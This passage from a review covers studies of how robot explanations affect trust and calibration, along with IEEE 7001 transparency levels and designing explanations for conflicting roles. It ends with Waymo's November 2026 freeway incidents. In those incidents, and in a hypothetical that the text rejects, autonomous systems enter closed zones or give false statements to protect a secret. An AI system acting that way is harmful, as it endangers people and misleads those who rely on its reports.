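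### A scout robot with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill's *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* tested explanations from both a perfect robot and a flawed one. Online participants carried out three simulated reconnaissance missions, each time searching eight buildings in a town. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation, and the team had to restart the search of that town.

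One version of the robot was always right. The other had a working chemical sensor and microphone, but its camera sometimes missed armed gunmen, so the robot occasionally called a dangerous building safe. Participants found out whether the robot was right each time they entered a building.

The researchers also varied what the robot told people. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), covers four versions:

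- **No explanation:** only the verdict, such as "I think the place is safe."
- **Two sensors:** the verdict and what the chemical sensor and camera had found.
- **Three sensors:** the same, plus what the microphone had picked up.
- **Confidence:** the verdict and a figure, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

The table gives the results for the robot with the faulty camera.

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
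|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability, out of 7 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Decisions that followed its advice | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Successful missions | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |

The three-sensor and confidence explanations significantly improved every measure except how often people followed the robot. The two-sensor explanation had almost no effect. If the camera detected no gunmen, participants who doubted the camera had no other way to tell whether gunmen were inside. The three-sensor explanation added a microphone reading, so hostile voices in a supposedly empty building gave participants a reason to put on the gear.

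At first sight, the trust ratings look like a failure of calibration. People who received confidence figures rated the faulty robot's ability at 6.15, almost the same as the 6.18 that others gave the perfect robot with the same kind of explanation. Their decisions tell a different story. Wang, Pynadath and Hill put the robot's error rate at 16.7 per cent, or one recommendation in six. If *F* is the share of recommendations people followed, *K* the share of correct decisions and *b* the share of bad advice they followed, then:

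*F* − *K* = (2*b* − 1) / 6

Without explanations, people followed about 57 per cent of the bad advice and 78 per cent of the good. With confidence figures, they followed about 28 per cent of the bad advice and 96 per cent of the good. The calibration gap therefore grew from roughly 21 points to 68. These are estimates from group averages, and restarted missions may have changed the mix of good and bad advice, but the improvement is large. Wang, Pynadath and Hill suggest that people trusted the explaining robot more because it was more useful to them, which seems right, since people can work better with a robot that warns them when it may be wrong.

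Self-rated understanding is less reliable evidence of actual understanding. People who received a confidence figure felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, but the figure did not cover its sensors, so they could not have told a technician that the camera was broken. Across all participants, self-rated understanding correlated strongly with trust (0.71) but only weakly with mission success (0.18).

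Explanations made no significant difference to any measure when the robot was perfect. People who received no explanations already followed it 93 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement.

The two papers share most of their data, so they count as one experiment, with 202 people in the larger analysis. The researchers ran the no-explanation and two-sensor versions first, then added the other two in a second round after seeing the disappointing results. This weakens the most important comparison, which is between people recruited at different times. The analysis includes only 81 of the 100 people assigned to the second round, because the rest left early or skipped questions. If the least attentive people dropped out, the two successful explanations will look better than they are. A difference as large as 52 against 97 per cent is probably real despite these problems, but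 its exact size may be wrong.

### A board game with two equal players

Explanations had much less effect in *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022). Ninety-two people watched videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing Ultimate Tic-tac-toe. In this game, nine small boards make up one large board, which makes it difficult for a newcomer to see who is winning. One robot gave a reason for each move, for example that it had stopped its opponent from winning a small board, while the other only announced its moves. In a control group, neither robot gave reasons.

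Each person saw three short clips, bet on a winner after each, and then rated both robots. Explaining made a robot seem more lively and human-like, perhaps simply because it talked more. It did not make the robot seem more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe.

The explanations did not attract more bets either. In the control group, people placed 57 bets on the red robot (61 per cent) and 36 on the blue one, although the two behaved alike. Ambsdorf and colleagues suspect that colour, voice or seating position influenced people. When the red robot explained its moves, its share was lower, at 54 per cent.

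These results are less disappointing than they look, because both robots used the same learned program and were equally good at the game. A well-calibrated viewer should not have rated the explaining robot as more competent. Its reasons also came from separate software, which applied one of 12 hand-written rules to justify each move after the program had chosen it, so they were not faithful explanations. If such reasons had raised people's bets, that would have been evidence of misplaced trust.

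Each robot made only three moves in the clips, so people had little chance to use what they heard. They also didn't have to decide whether to follow advice. The study is good evidence that reasons don't automatically impress people, but it provides little evidence about whether reasons help someone work with a robot.

### When a full explanation does worse than none

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared short explanations, long explanations and no explanation. The software stores the agent's goals and possible plans as a tree. To explain an action, it collects the goals that the action served, the conditions that made it possible and the preferences that counted against other options. To explain why the agent did one thing instead of another, it drops every reason that applies equally to both.

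In one example, an agent fetches coffee from a kitchen and needs a staff card to get in. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. The answer to the contrastive question "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" contains two reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the contrastive answers stayed about the same length even as the full ones grew beyond ten reasons.

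Winikoff then had people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenes for each. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff kept 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those that failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones. Median trust was 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.0 for the pancake robot, and 3.67 compared with 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation, where the medians were 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone. In two of the six scenes, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received no explanation.

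Winikoff suggests that a long or complicated explanation may reduce confidence. A list of six reasons also gives the reader six things to disagree with. Both suggestions are plausible, but the study did not test them.

People's preferences didn't match these effects. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenes and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scene, the contrastive version explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Readers had perhaps not thought of tossing it, and the explanation left out what they probably wanted to know, that the pancake was ready to flip. A contrastive explanation that uses the wrong foil can be correct without telling readers what they want to know.

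Winikoff treats higher trust as a good result because both systems in the study were trustworthy. The experiment therefore shows that contrastive explanations can reduce trust less than full ones do, but it can't show whether readers would have noticed a bad decision.

### Evidence from operators of automated systems

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) asked how much nuclear plant operators should see of the automation they supervise. They distinguished two opposite meanings of transparency. "Seeing-into" transparency shows the operator what the automation is doing and why, while "seeing-through" transparency makes the automation so unobtrusive that the operator doesn't notice it.

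They reviewed tests of a prominent seeing-into framework, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, which adds information to a display in levels. Most of the tests came from military research, and the results were inconsistent:

- **Performance** sometimes improved with more information and sometimes didn't follow the predicted pattern.
- **Workload** effects were mostly weak, or appeared in only some parts of the measure.
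- **Trust** rose convincingly in one study, but only in certain portions of the data in another.
- **Situation awareness** improved slightly in one study and not at all in another, and several studies did not report it.

Some of this inconsistency may come from the displays, because different research teams, and sometimes the same team, put different information at the same level. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted more comparisons with a display that had none of the added information. Without them, researchers can learn whether level three beats level two but not whether either is better than adding nothing.

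Later studies of people supervising automation also found mixed results. Explanations helped the marine officers studied by Jose and colleagues but could add to their mental workload. The clearest gain was that the behaviour of the self-driving car with named concepts became easier to predict.

The report's main case study shows what can happen when operators can't see what an automated system is doing. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed that the software would work reliably in the background, and left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, and the pilots struggled to counter a system they could not see or understand.

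Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that operators should see everything. They point out that electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves thousands of lives a year. In a 2009 control-room experiment, showing operators how the automation worked overloaded them and distracted them from their main tasks. Whether people need an explanation seems to depend largely on whether they may have to step in. Drivers rarely have to correct stability control, but pilots had to correct MCAS within moments.

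### Robots that enforce rules

Unlike an operator, a person turned away from a door by a security robot is deciding whether to accept an order, and may have no authority to overrule it. *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026), by Xin Ye and Lionel Robert, examines how two kinds of fairness affect trust in such robots. Interactional fairness concerns how the robot treats people, including whether it gives them a reason. Distributive fairness concerns outcomes, such as whether the same rule applies to everyone. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026), clear explanations and consistent enforcement both increased trust.

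This fits earlier work by Valentina Pitardi. In an interview with the business school SKEMA, *Pr. Valentina Pitardi* (2025), she says that people follow instructions from robots less readily than instructions from humans because they feel less fairly treated. Giving a reason for the instruction may partly offset this. However, *Something Is Unfair. Can You Explain Why?* (2026) notes that the effect of an explanation can depend on its type, people's goals and how unfair the situation is.

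More trust is a good result here only if the robot is applying the right rule. Suppose a robot at the waste store fails to recognise the electrician as staff and politely tells her that visitors may not enter. A clear reason helps her if it leads her to show her pass, but if it only makes her more willing to leave, the robot's mistake is more likely to go uncorrected. A study of trust calibration would need to include wrongly applied rules and count how often people challenge them.

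### Over-reliance and lost attention

Critics can argue that explanations make people follow robots too readily. That tendency can be strong in emergencies. TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* describes a mock fire at Georgia Tech with 42 volunteers. People followed a guide robot even after it had proved unreliable, and after the researchers had told some of them that it had broken down.

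A virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, had a similar result. According to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026), nearly three in five participants followed a robot into a deadly simulated fire after seeing it get lost and hearing it admit mistakes.

These experiments show that people over-rely on robots, but not that explanations cause it. A study by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Wang, Pynadath and Hill discuss, provides more direct evidence. People who were told beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even though it was unreliable. The explanation gave them a reason to forgive errors but didn't help them spot new ones.

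In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a robotic or virtual human partner led participants through a dangerous area and failed to warn them of a hazard. It then explained either that it had not detected the threat or that it had knowingly chosen a faster, riskier route. Saying it had not detected the threat repaired people's trust in its ability, benevolence and integrity, while saying it had chosen the riskier route repaired only their trust in its ability. People can reasonably forgive an honest mistake when judging a partner's intentions, but admitting the mistake doesn't make a robot better at detecting the next hazard, so they should still rate its ability lower.

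Robb and colleagues' lists of events likewise raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. A persuasive explanation could also worsen novices' overconfidence.

Explanations also take time and attention. In the reconnaissance experiment, people could ignore the robot and wear protective gear into every building, which would add about eight minutes per mission. Compared with a simple rule like that, an explanation is worth reading only if it saves more time and attention than it takes. All the incomplete responses in the larger analysis came from people who received explanations. This might reflect fatigue, although most of them were in the second round, which could have differed in other ways. Together with the findings on overloaded control-room operators and Winikoff's full explanations, this is enough to show that an extra explanation can do harm.

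### Stating limits and uncertainty

Designers can try to prevent over-reliance by having the robot communicate the limits of its knowledge. The evidence so far suggests that this works when the information helps people make the specific decision they face, but that general warnings have little effect.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested a general warning about a robot's advice in a simulation where participants decided whether people in images were enemies or civilians. The robot commented on each choice. Participants knew that its abilities were limited and its advice might be wrong, and the advice was in fact random. About two-thirds of participants still changed their minds when the robot disagreed, according to UC Merced's news release *Study* (2024).

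Even a warning that people heed may not help much. In the invented example at the start of this section, suppose the operator hears that the rover is wrong one time in five and becomes more cautious. He follows 60 per cent of its good advice instead of 80, and 10 per cent of its bad advice instead of 30. The calibration gap is still 50 points, and the share of his decisions that are correct falls from 78 per cent to 66. He enters fewer contaminated aisles, which may justify that drop, but he is no better at telling which advice is bad.

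The confidence figures in the reconnaissance experiment worked because they tended to fall when the robot was wrong. The robot used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for making decisions when some facts are hidden. It combined its sensor readings into a probability that each building was safe, and reported that probability as its confidence. A simplified example shows how a faulty camera affects the figure.

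Suppose half the buildings contain gunmen. The robot's software assumes that the camera gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. It also assumes that the microphone picks up hostile talk in 80 per cent of buildings with gunmen and 20 per cent of those without. If the camera reports no gunmen but the microphone picks up hostile talk, the probability that the building is safe is:

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

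If the talk is friendly, the same calculation gives about 97 per cent. The robot calls the building safe in both cases, but the listener can tell from the lower figure that the robot's sensors disagree. A robot with only the camera would have no way to notice that the camera had stopped working, so it would still report 90 per cent confidence whenever the camera detected nothing.

A confidence figure should therefore match the robot's overall record and also differ between good and bad advice. A robot that is right five times in six could report "83% confident" every time, which would be accurate overall but wouldn't help anyone decide when to overrule it. Engineers need to check that the figure separates good advice from bad before the robot goes into service, because people may not notice a useless figure, as Conlon and colleagues' random reports showed.

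How to phrase the confidence figure is less certain. In research reviewed by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, people making medical decisions did better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", but said they preferred words. Another study found that people gave numbers less weight when they also received anecdotal evidence. A vivid description of the camera images might therefore lead people to give less weight to the confidence figure next to it.

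The best evidence that robots should state their uncertainty comes from one online experiment with about 20 people in each group. Participants found out whether the robot had been right as soon as they entered a building, so they could learn, for example, that they needed protective gear whenever the robot gave a figure below 75 per cent. A remote operator may wait hours to find out whether an aisle was contaminated, and someone in a burning building has no time to learn from feedback. Practising beforehand with accurate and inaccurate robots, as suggested earlier for operators, could provide some of that feedback.

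The three-sensor explanation performed about as well as the confidence figure but took longer to read. The figure is probably enough for someone deciding whether to put on protective gear. Someone repairing the robot needs the sensor readings, because "69% confident" doesn't show that the camera is at fault.

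## One robot, several groups: specifying explanations when needs conflict

A technician repairing the rover and someone deciding whether to put on protective gear need different explanations. A robot that can send each a separate message can satisfy both. Needs conflict when people hear the same loudspeaker, when answering one person would reveal another's secrets, or when two people want the robot to do opposite things.

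### Four conflicts

When listeners share a channel, a full explanation for one can delay an urgent warning to another. Suppose the waste-store rover has one loudspeaker and is about to reverse towards a worker, just as her supervisor asks why it abandoned its route. A full answer, with the reading, the rule and the rejected routes, might take 30 words. At about 150 words a minute, that would last 12 seconds, and a rover moving at half a metre per second would cover six metres in that time. "Reversing to the door" takes less than two seconds to say. The rover should give the warning first, and answer the supervisor after it has stopped or on a separate screen.

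Plain words can leave out the condition that makes a statement true. Suppose the rover's software marks an aisle as safe when the radiation there will not damage the rover's electronics. A visitor who hears "the aisle is safe" will assume she can walk in. A radiation specialist would rather hear the dose rate, the limit and what the limit protects, but those details would mean little to the visitor. The rover could say "I can go in there, but it may not be safe for you", which is plain and correct, though the specialist still can't use it.

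Openness can conflict with privacy and security. If a hospital cleaning robot skips a room because the patient has an infectious disease, the person who cleans the room by hand needs to know why. But if the robot announces the reason in the corridor, visitors who hear it learn about the patient's health. Winfield and colleagues describe a similar problem with a fictional robot teddy bear, whose explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. They also point out that secrecy is often a system's first protection against attackers. In the waste store, a thief could use a full account of the rover's route to find the drums.

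A worker and a remote operator can also disagree about what the robot should do. Suppose the rover is stuck against a drum and spinning its wheels a metre from a worker. The operator has seen it free itself many times, like the experienced people in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study, and wants to give it another minute. The worker can't tell which way it will lurch and wants to stop it. The rover might resolve the disagreement by announcing "I will reverse one metre in ten seconds", which gives her time to move. In case she still wants to stop it, someone needs to decide beforehand whose wish counts.

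*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes who controls the robot at a given moment, which can change during a mission, from who can override it, which the design fixes in advance. For the rover, engineers could let the operator control recovery but allow anyone within reach to stop it, with no way for the operator to cancel the stop remotely. This rule makes sense for most slow ground robots, since a few minutes' delay from an unnecessary stop is better than the risk of the robot moving and crushing someone's foot. It would need an exception for a rover that is blocking an emergency exit.

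The rule also determines part of what the rover has to explain. The operator needs to know that a worker pressed the button and where she is standing, or he may mistake the stop for a fault and try to restart the rover. The worker needs to know whether the rover can start again by itself.

### Asking people what they need

Interviews can reveal conflicts like these before anyone builds the robot. *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (Taylor, Jay and colleagues, 2022) used interviews to study explanations in the nuclear industry. Interview questions are easier to answer when they concern a specific scenario. For the waste store, an engineer could describe the rover turning away from an aisle, then ask a worker, an operator and an inspector what they would want to know, what they would do with the answer and how long they could wait for it. If the worker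 says she would leave the aisle and the operator says he would write a report, the engineer learns that the worker needs the answer first.

In *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, drivers, legal experts, first responders and AI developers. The interviews were based on real crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. Patel asked the interviewees what they wanted explained, turned their questions into technical requirements, and then looked for explanation methods that could meet those requirements.

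The questions covered how the system perceived the scene, how it steered and braked, how it warned the driver and disengaged, and how its designers had built and trained it. Patel's detailed analysis of one participant covers all of these, while the analysis of another leaves out the warning and disengagement. An engineer who had interviewed only the second participant might have built a system that could explain the braking but not why Autopilot handed back control moments before a crash.

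Patel concludes that an explanation must be technically accurate, but that whether it is adequate depends mainly on the listener's situation and how they intend to use the explanation. The project tested whether interviews could produce usable requirements, but not whether explanations built to those requirements would satisfy the people who had asked for them.

For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, for an average of 23 minutes each. The interviewees disagreed most sharply over whether people want explanations at all. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had.

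The interviewees wanted to know how a system fails and misleads people as much as how it works. They also wanted access to engineers and vendors they trusted. A robot's messages can't provide that access, so a specification for the rover might have to include a contact telephone number. Some interviewees had to explain the system to someone else, a need designers could easily miss. For example, a remote operator may understand "dose rate above limit, sector 4" but still want a plain sentence to pass on to the worker in the aisle.

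The respondents were all mid-career or senior professionals with postgraduate degrees, so we can learn little from their answers about a visitor or a newly hired cleaner. Four described themselves as end users, but none had that as their main current role.

Researchers have often assigned needs to groups without asking them. In one scheme that Hoffman and colleagues review, users need explanations that build trust, people affected by a decision need to judge whether it was fair, regulators need to know that it was fair and safe, and developers need to find faults. The scheme is sensible, but the interviews gave only limited support to the idea that each group needs its own kind of explanation. All but two of the interviewees had worked in more than one role, and people in the same group could have different responsibilities. It is therefore safer to design an explanation for a role, such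 as "deciding whether to restart the rover", than for a group, and to let one person switch between roles.

Engineers have to turn the wishes people express in interviews into requirements they can build and test. If an operator says "I want to know when it's lost", the requirement might be that the rover must alert the operator within five seconds whenever its position estimate could be wrong by more than a metre. The same wish from the worker may call for a different requirement, such as that the rover must stop before it announces that it is lost.

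Engineers can also compare their list with requirements from other projects to find gaps. Mavridou and colleagues sorted 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, into six broad categories and 21 narrower ones. The categories also fitted 412 of 448 requirements from other sources. A useful distinction is between keeping people informed and helping them decide. Showing the rover's battery level keeps the operator informed. Recommending that he recall it, explaining why, and telling him when there isn't enough data for a recommendation all help him decide. A specification that covers only the first could give him plenty of data without helping him use it.

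### The groups and levels in IEEE 7001

The IEEE standard on transparency gives designers a more formal way to specify how transparent a robot should be to each group. It covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, no transparency, to 5, the highest level the standard's drafters thought achievable. Each level is defined by a property an assessor can check, such as the robot having a certain kind of log.

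Winfield and colleagues give these levels for robots, abbreviated from the draft.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings for playback |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
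| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The same log, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has everything in levels 1 to 3. The end-user levels are not cumulative, so a designer could provide the simulation without the manual.

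For the rover's detour, a level 2 log would show a high radiation reading followed by a turn. Level 3 would add the decision to take the outer route, and level 4 would add that the rover chose it because of the reading. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple data recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Level 4 is meant to record the reasons those recorders left out.

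The standard treats the groups as independent, so a robot can have a high level for one and a low level for another. In practice, the levels are connected, because a faithful answer to "why did you just do that?" needs a log of the robot's reasons, which the investigators' scale requires only at level 4. Anyone specifying the user function should therefore specify the log as well.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, and a user manual can be enough to reach that level. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want companies to state the level reached for each group. They recommend choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment, which covers physical hazards as well as harms such as deception and loss of privacy.

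The IEEE Standards Association presents the published standard alongside CertifAIEd, a certification programme that covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. The Association does not say how many systems companies have assessed, and the robots in Winfield and colleagues' two worked examples are fictional, so it is unclear how widely manufacturers use the standard.

A larger problem for the people in this story is that "users" includes both the worker and the remote operator, despite their different needs. The end-user levels also don't specify where the answer appears or how quickly. A "why did you just do that?" button in the control room would meet level 3 without giving the worker an explanation. The visitor might count as a user if she gives the rover an instruction, and as a bystander if she only steps out of its way.

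Designers can fix this by dividing users into subgroups and setting levels for each. For the rover, the worker might need level 3 in a spoken answer that lasts no more than three seconds and follows any warning of movement. The operator might need levels 3 and 4, with the reading, its timestamp and a camera image. Neither specification would be much use to the other person.

### A vacuum cleaner for hospitals

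Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the standard with an imaginary company, nextVac, that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals, clinics and care homes. The company first visits these places and talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, then sets the following levels.

| Group | Level | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide for the robot's operators and facilities managers |
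| General public | 1 and 2 | An obviously mechanical design, lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, visible signs of where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, descriptions of the system and its testing, and a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
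| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Evidence of quality management, an ethical risk assessment and ethical governance, with complete audit trails |

The company uses this table to write a first design, does an ethical risk assessment of that design, and revises both until the product is feasible and acceptable. It also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It decides against "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. For the same reason, and because the robot does not learn, it decides that investigators don't need the reasons for each decision.

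Writing down these omissions is one of the best parts of the method, because people can then challenge them. A robot with few behaviours may still have several reasons for each. If the vacuum cleaner turns back at a ward door, it may have detected a person, mistaken a shiny floor for a drop, or reached the edge of its map. A nurse would see the same light in every case. Investigators could perhaps work out the reason from the sensor data, but recording it would be easy and would save them from guessing.

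The specification also contains a conflict between openness and privacy. Since the investigators' levels are cumulative, level 3 includes the level 1 requirement to record the robot's surroundings for playback. In a hospital, a camera recording would almost certainly show patients, yet the company promises to store no personal data. Applying the standard reveals this conflict, but the company has to resolve it. It might record only distances to nearby objects, which would show that the robot hit something but perhaps not whether that was a trolley or a person. Or it could delete video after a short time unless there is a collision, and tell the public that it does this.

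Patients are missing from the list of people the company consults. The specification includes them only as members of the public, although someone confined to bed can't walk away from a robot as a visitor can. A company following the method carefully would probably add patients as a subgroup.

### One record with several views

The main way to design for conflicting needs is to keep one record of what the robot sensed, believed and decided, and give each role its own view of it. Han and Norton propose storing the levels of an explanation with links between them, so that someone who hears a short version can ask for more detail. A user could also switch between levels or see two at once. Hoffman and colleagues describe a similar IBM demonstration for loan decisions, which has separate displays for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist, each more complex than the last.

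Suppose the rover has recorded a pallet in the corridor and high radiation in the side passage, and has decided to take the long way round. The views could look like this.

| Role | First message | More on request | Kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | "High radiation in the side passage. Keep out." | The reading, its time and the rover's next movement | Nothing that affects her safety |
| Remote operator | "Taking the long way. Pallet in corridor, radiation in side passage. Arriving 10:55." | Camera image, readings and the routes it rejected | Personal data he doesn't need |
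| Visitor | "I'm going another way. Please stay with your guide." | A plain reason | Positions of drums and security equipment |
| Accident investigator | None during the mission | The whole record, including what each person heard | Nothing relevant to the accident |

Layered explanations resolve much of the conflict between speed and completeness, since a short first message can be followed by more detail. They also let engineers phrase the same fact plainly for the visitor and precisely for the operator. But they help only people who can ask for more. A worker with both hands on a load may never get past the first message, so it has to contain everything she needs to stay safe.

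The record also has to last long enough for the people who use it. HERB, a research robot that Han and Norton mention, typically produces 0.1 gigabytes of data a minute, or 48 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift. Robots commonly save space by replacing old data with new. That suits an operator, who asks about the last few minutes, but it could destroy evidence that an investigator needs next month. Engineers can keep decisions and reasons for years, since they take up little space, and delete most raw data sooner. An investigator who wants more detail may then find that the raw data behind a decision has been deleted.

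### Whether the views can contradict each other

In principle, views of one record should agree. If the record contains no contradictions, everything in it can be true at once. Any two statements that follow from it would then also be true, so they can't contradict each other. This holds only if both statements come from the same version of the record and people understand the words as the engineers intended.

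The versions can differ when a data link is slow. If someone removes the pallet at 10:43, the worker may hear that the corridor is clear while the operator is still reading that it is blocked. Showing the time of the record on each explanation would let them see why they disagree. A language model that phrases each version separately can also introduce differences, such as a "probably" in only one of them.

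Two true explanations can also seem to contradict each other. If the rover tells people only the facts they are missing, as in model reconciliation, the worker hears that it is avoiding the radiation and the operator hears that it is avoiding the pallet. When they compare these explanations by radio, both may conclude that the rover is faulty. The rover could prevent this by telling both people that it has two reasons, even if it explains only one.

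Designers are more tempted to give groups contradictory explanations when the robot has to keep a secret. To protect the patient in the hospital room, a designer might have the robot tell visitors that it has finished cleaning there. If a visitor repeats this to the cleaner, the cleaner may leave the room dirty. The false statement would also fail IEEE 7001, which counts information as transparent only if it is honest. The robot could instead say, "I can't go in there, and I can't tell visitors why." This protects the patient almost as well, though a curious visitor may guess the reason.

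Engineers can test for most of these problems before the robot goes into service. They could generate every view for a set of recorded events, then show pairs of views to people from the two roles and ask whether both could be true. They would also learn whether "safe" means the same thing to a visitor as to a radiation specialist, which no software check could show.

### Who decides what each role may see

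A risk assessment can identify what might go wrong if the robot reveals too much or too little, but a person still has to decide how much it should reveal. The manufacturer knows what the robot can record, while the site's owner knows the security rules and who works there. Both may have reasons to keep embarrassing information from workers or investigators. Involving the people who receive the narrower views would be sensible, because they are the most likely to notice what is missing.

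For the waste store, the owner could set the restrictions with worker representatives and the site's security staff, and write down a reason for each one, as nextVac does for the levels it omits. No restriction should withhold facts about immediate danger from the person in danger. If the position of a leaking drum is secret and a visitor is walking towards it, the rover should tell her to stop and turn back, but it doesn't have to reveal what is in the drum.

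The robot also has to identify who is asking. A badge can identify the electrician as staff, but she may have left it in her van, and Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees show that one person often has several roles. To err towards caution, the rover could treat unrecognised people as visitors when protecting secrets and as workers when giving safety warnings.

Designers can grant access to the rover's decision record separately from control over the rover. An inspector might be able to read every decision the rover has made but not steer it, and a visitor who can see almost none of the record might still be allowed to press the stop button. If designers tie access to control, they may have to either show the visitor confidential information or deny her a way to protect herself.

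### Waymo's freeway incidents in November 2026

Two incidents with Waymo robotaxis on California freeways in November 2026 involved several of these groups at once. On November 5, three cars entered a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. On November 6, another car tried to get past the California Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

The officers on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic, so that someone could clear debris from the road. Potter describes a video taken from the front row of traffic in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually returned to its lane.

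On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the cars were an "imminent hazard" because they kept driving into active construction zones with workers and equipment. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept its cars running on city streets.

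The cars had made the same mistake in the spring. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after 13 incidents in closed construction zones, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Some of the cars had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

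News reports reveal fairly little about what anyone learned during the November incidents.

| Group | What the reports show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Police at the traffic break | The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident | Whether the car signalled its intentions to them |
| Construction workers on Route 101 | They may have been at risk, since the closure was active | Whether anyone warned them about the cars |
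| Waymo's remote staff | They can step in when a car has a problem | Whether the cars asked for help, and what the staff saw or advised |
| Passengers | No account of what they heard | Whether anyone was in the cars, and whether a screen or a person explained what was happening |
| The public | No injuries or collisions on Route 101, and company figures on overall safety | Why the software chose to enter the closure or approach the gap |

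One passenger's account gives some idea of what passengers may need. Elliot Slade told ABC7 that in May his Waymo drove through the cones on Highway 101 and sped up (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). A patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo," and Slade and his fiancé feared for their lives. He does not mention any explanation from the car or Waymo's staff, but the report is short, so this is weak evidence that there was none.

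At that moment, Slade needed to know whether the car was going to stop and how he could make it stop. Its reasons would probably have been of little use to him. The officers needed the same information from outside the car. On Interstate 280 they had to improvise, and one blocked the way with a patrol car. An outside display reading "Moving into the gap on the left" might have warned them earlier, but a direct way to order the car to stop would have been more useful.

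If a remote assistant was watching, the right explanation for them would have depended on which mistake the car had made. The car may have failed to recognise the traffic break and treated the patrol cars as ordinary stopped vehicles, or it may have recognised the police but wrongly decided that it was allowed to pass. "There is space to pass" would be true in both cases and could lead the assistant to approve the manoeuvre. "Several police cars are holding traffic, and I am not sure whether I may pass" would give the assistant a reason to refuse, but a car that didn't recognise the traffic break could not have produced that message.

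Investigators would also need to know which mistake the car made, because better detection would fix the first and better rules would fix the second. The video shows what the car did, and a log at level 3 of IEEE 7001 would add its decision to go for the gap. Only the reasons recorded at level 4 could directly show which mistake it made. It is not public whether Waymo has given the DMV such records.

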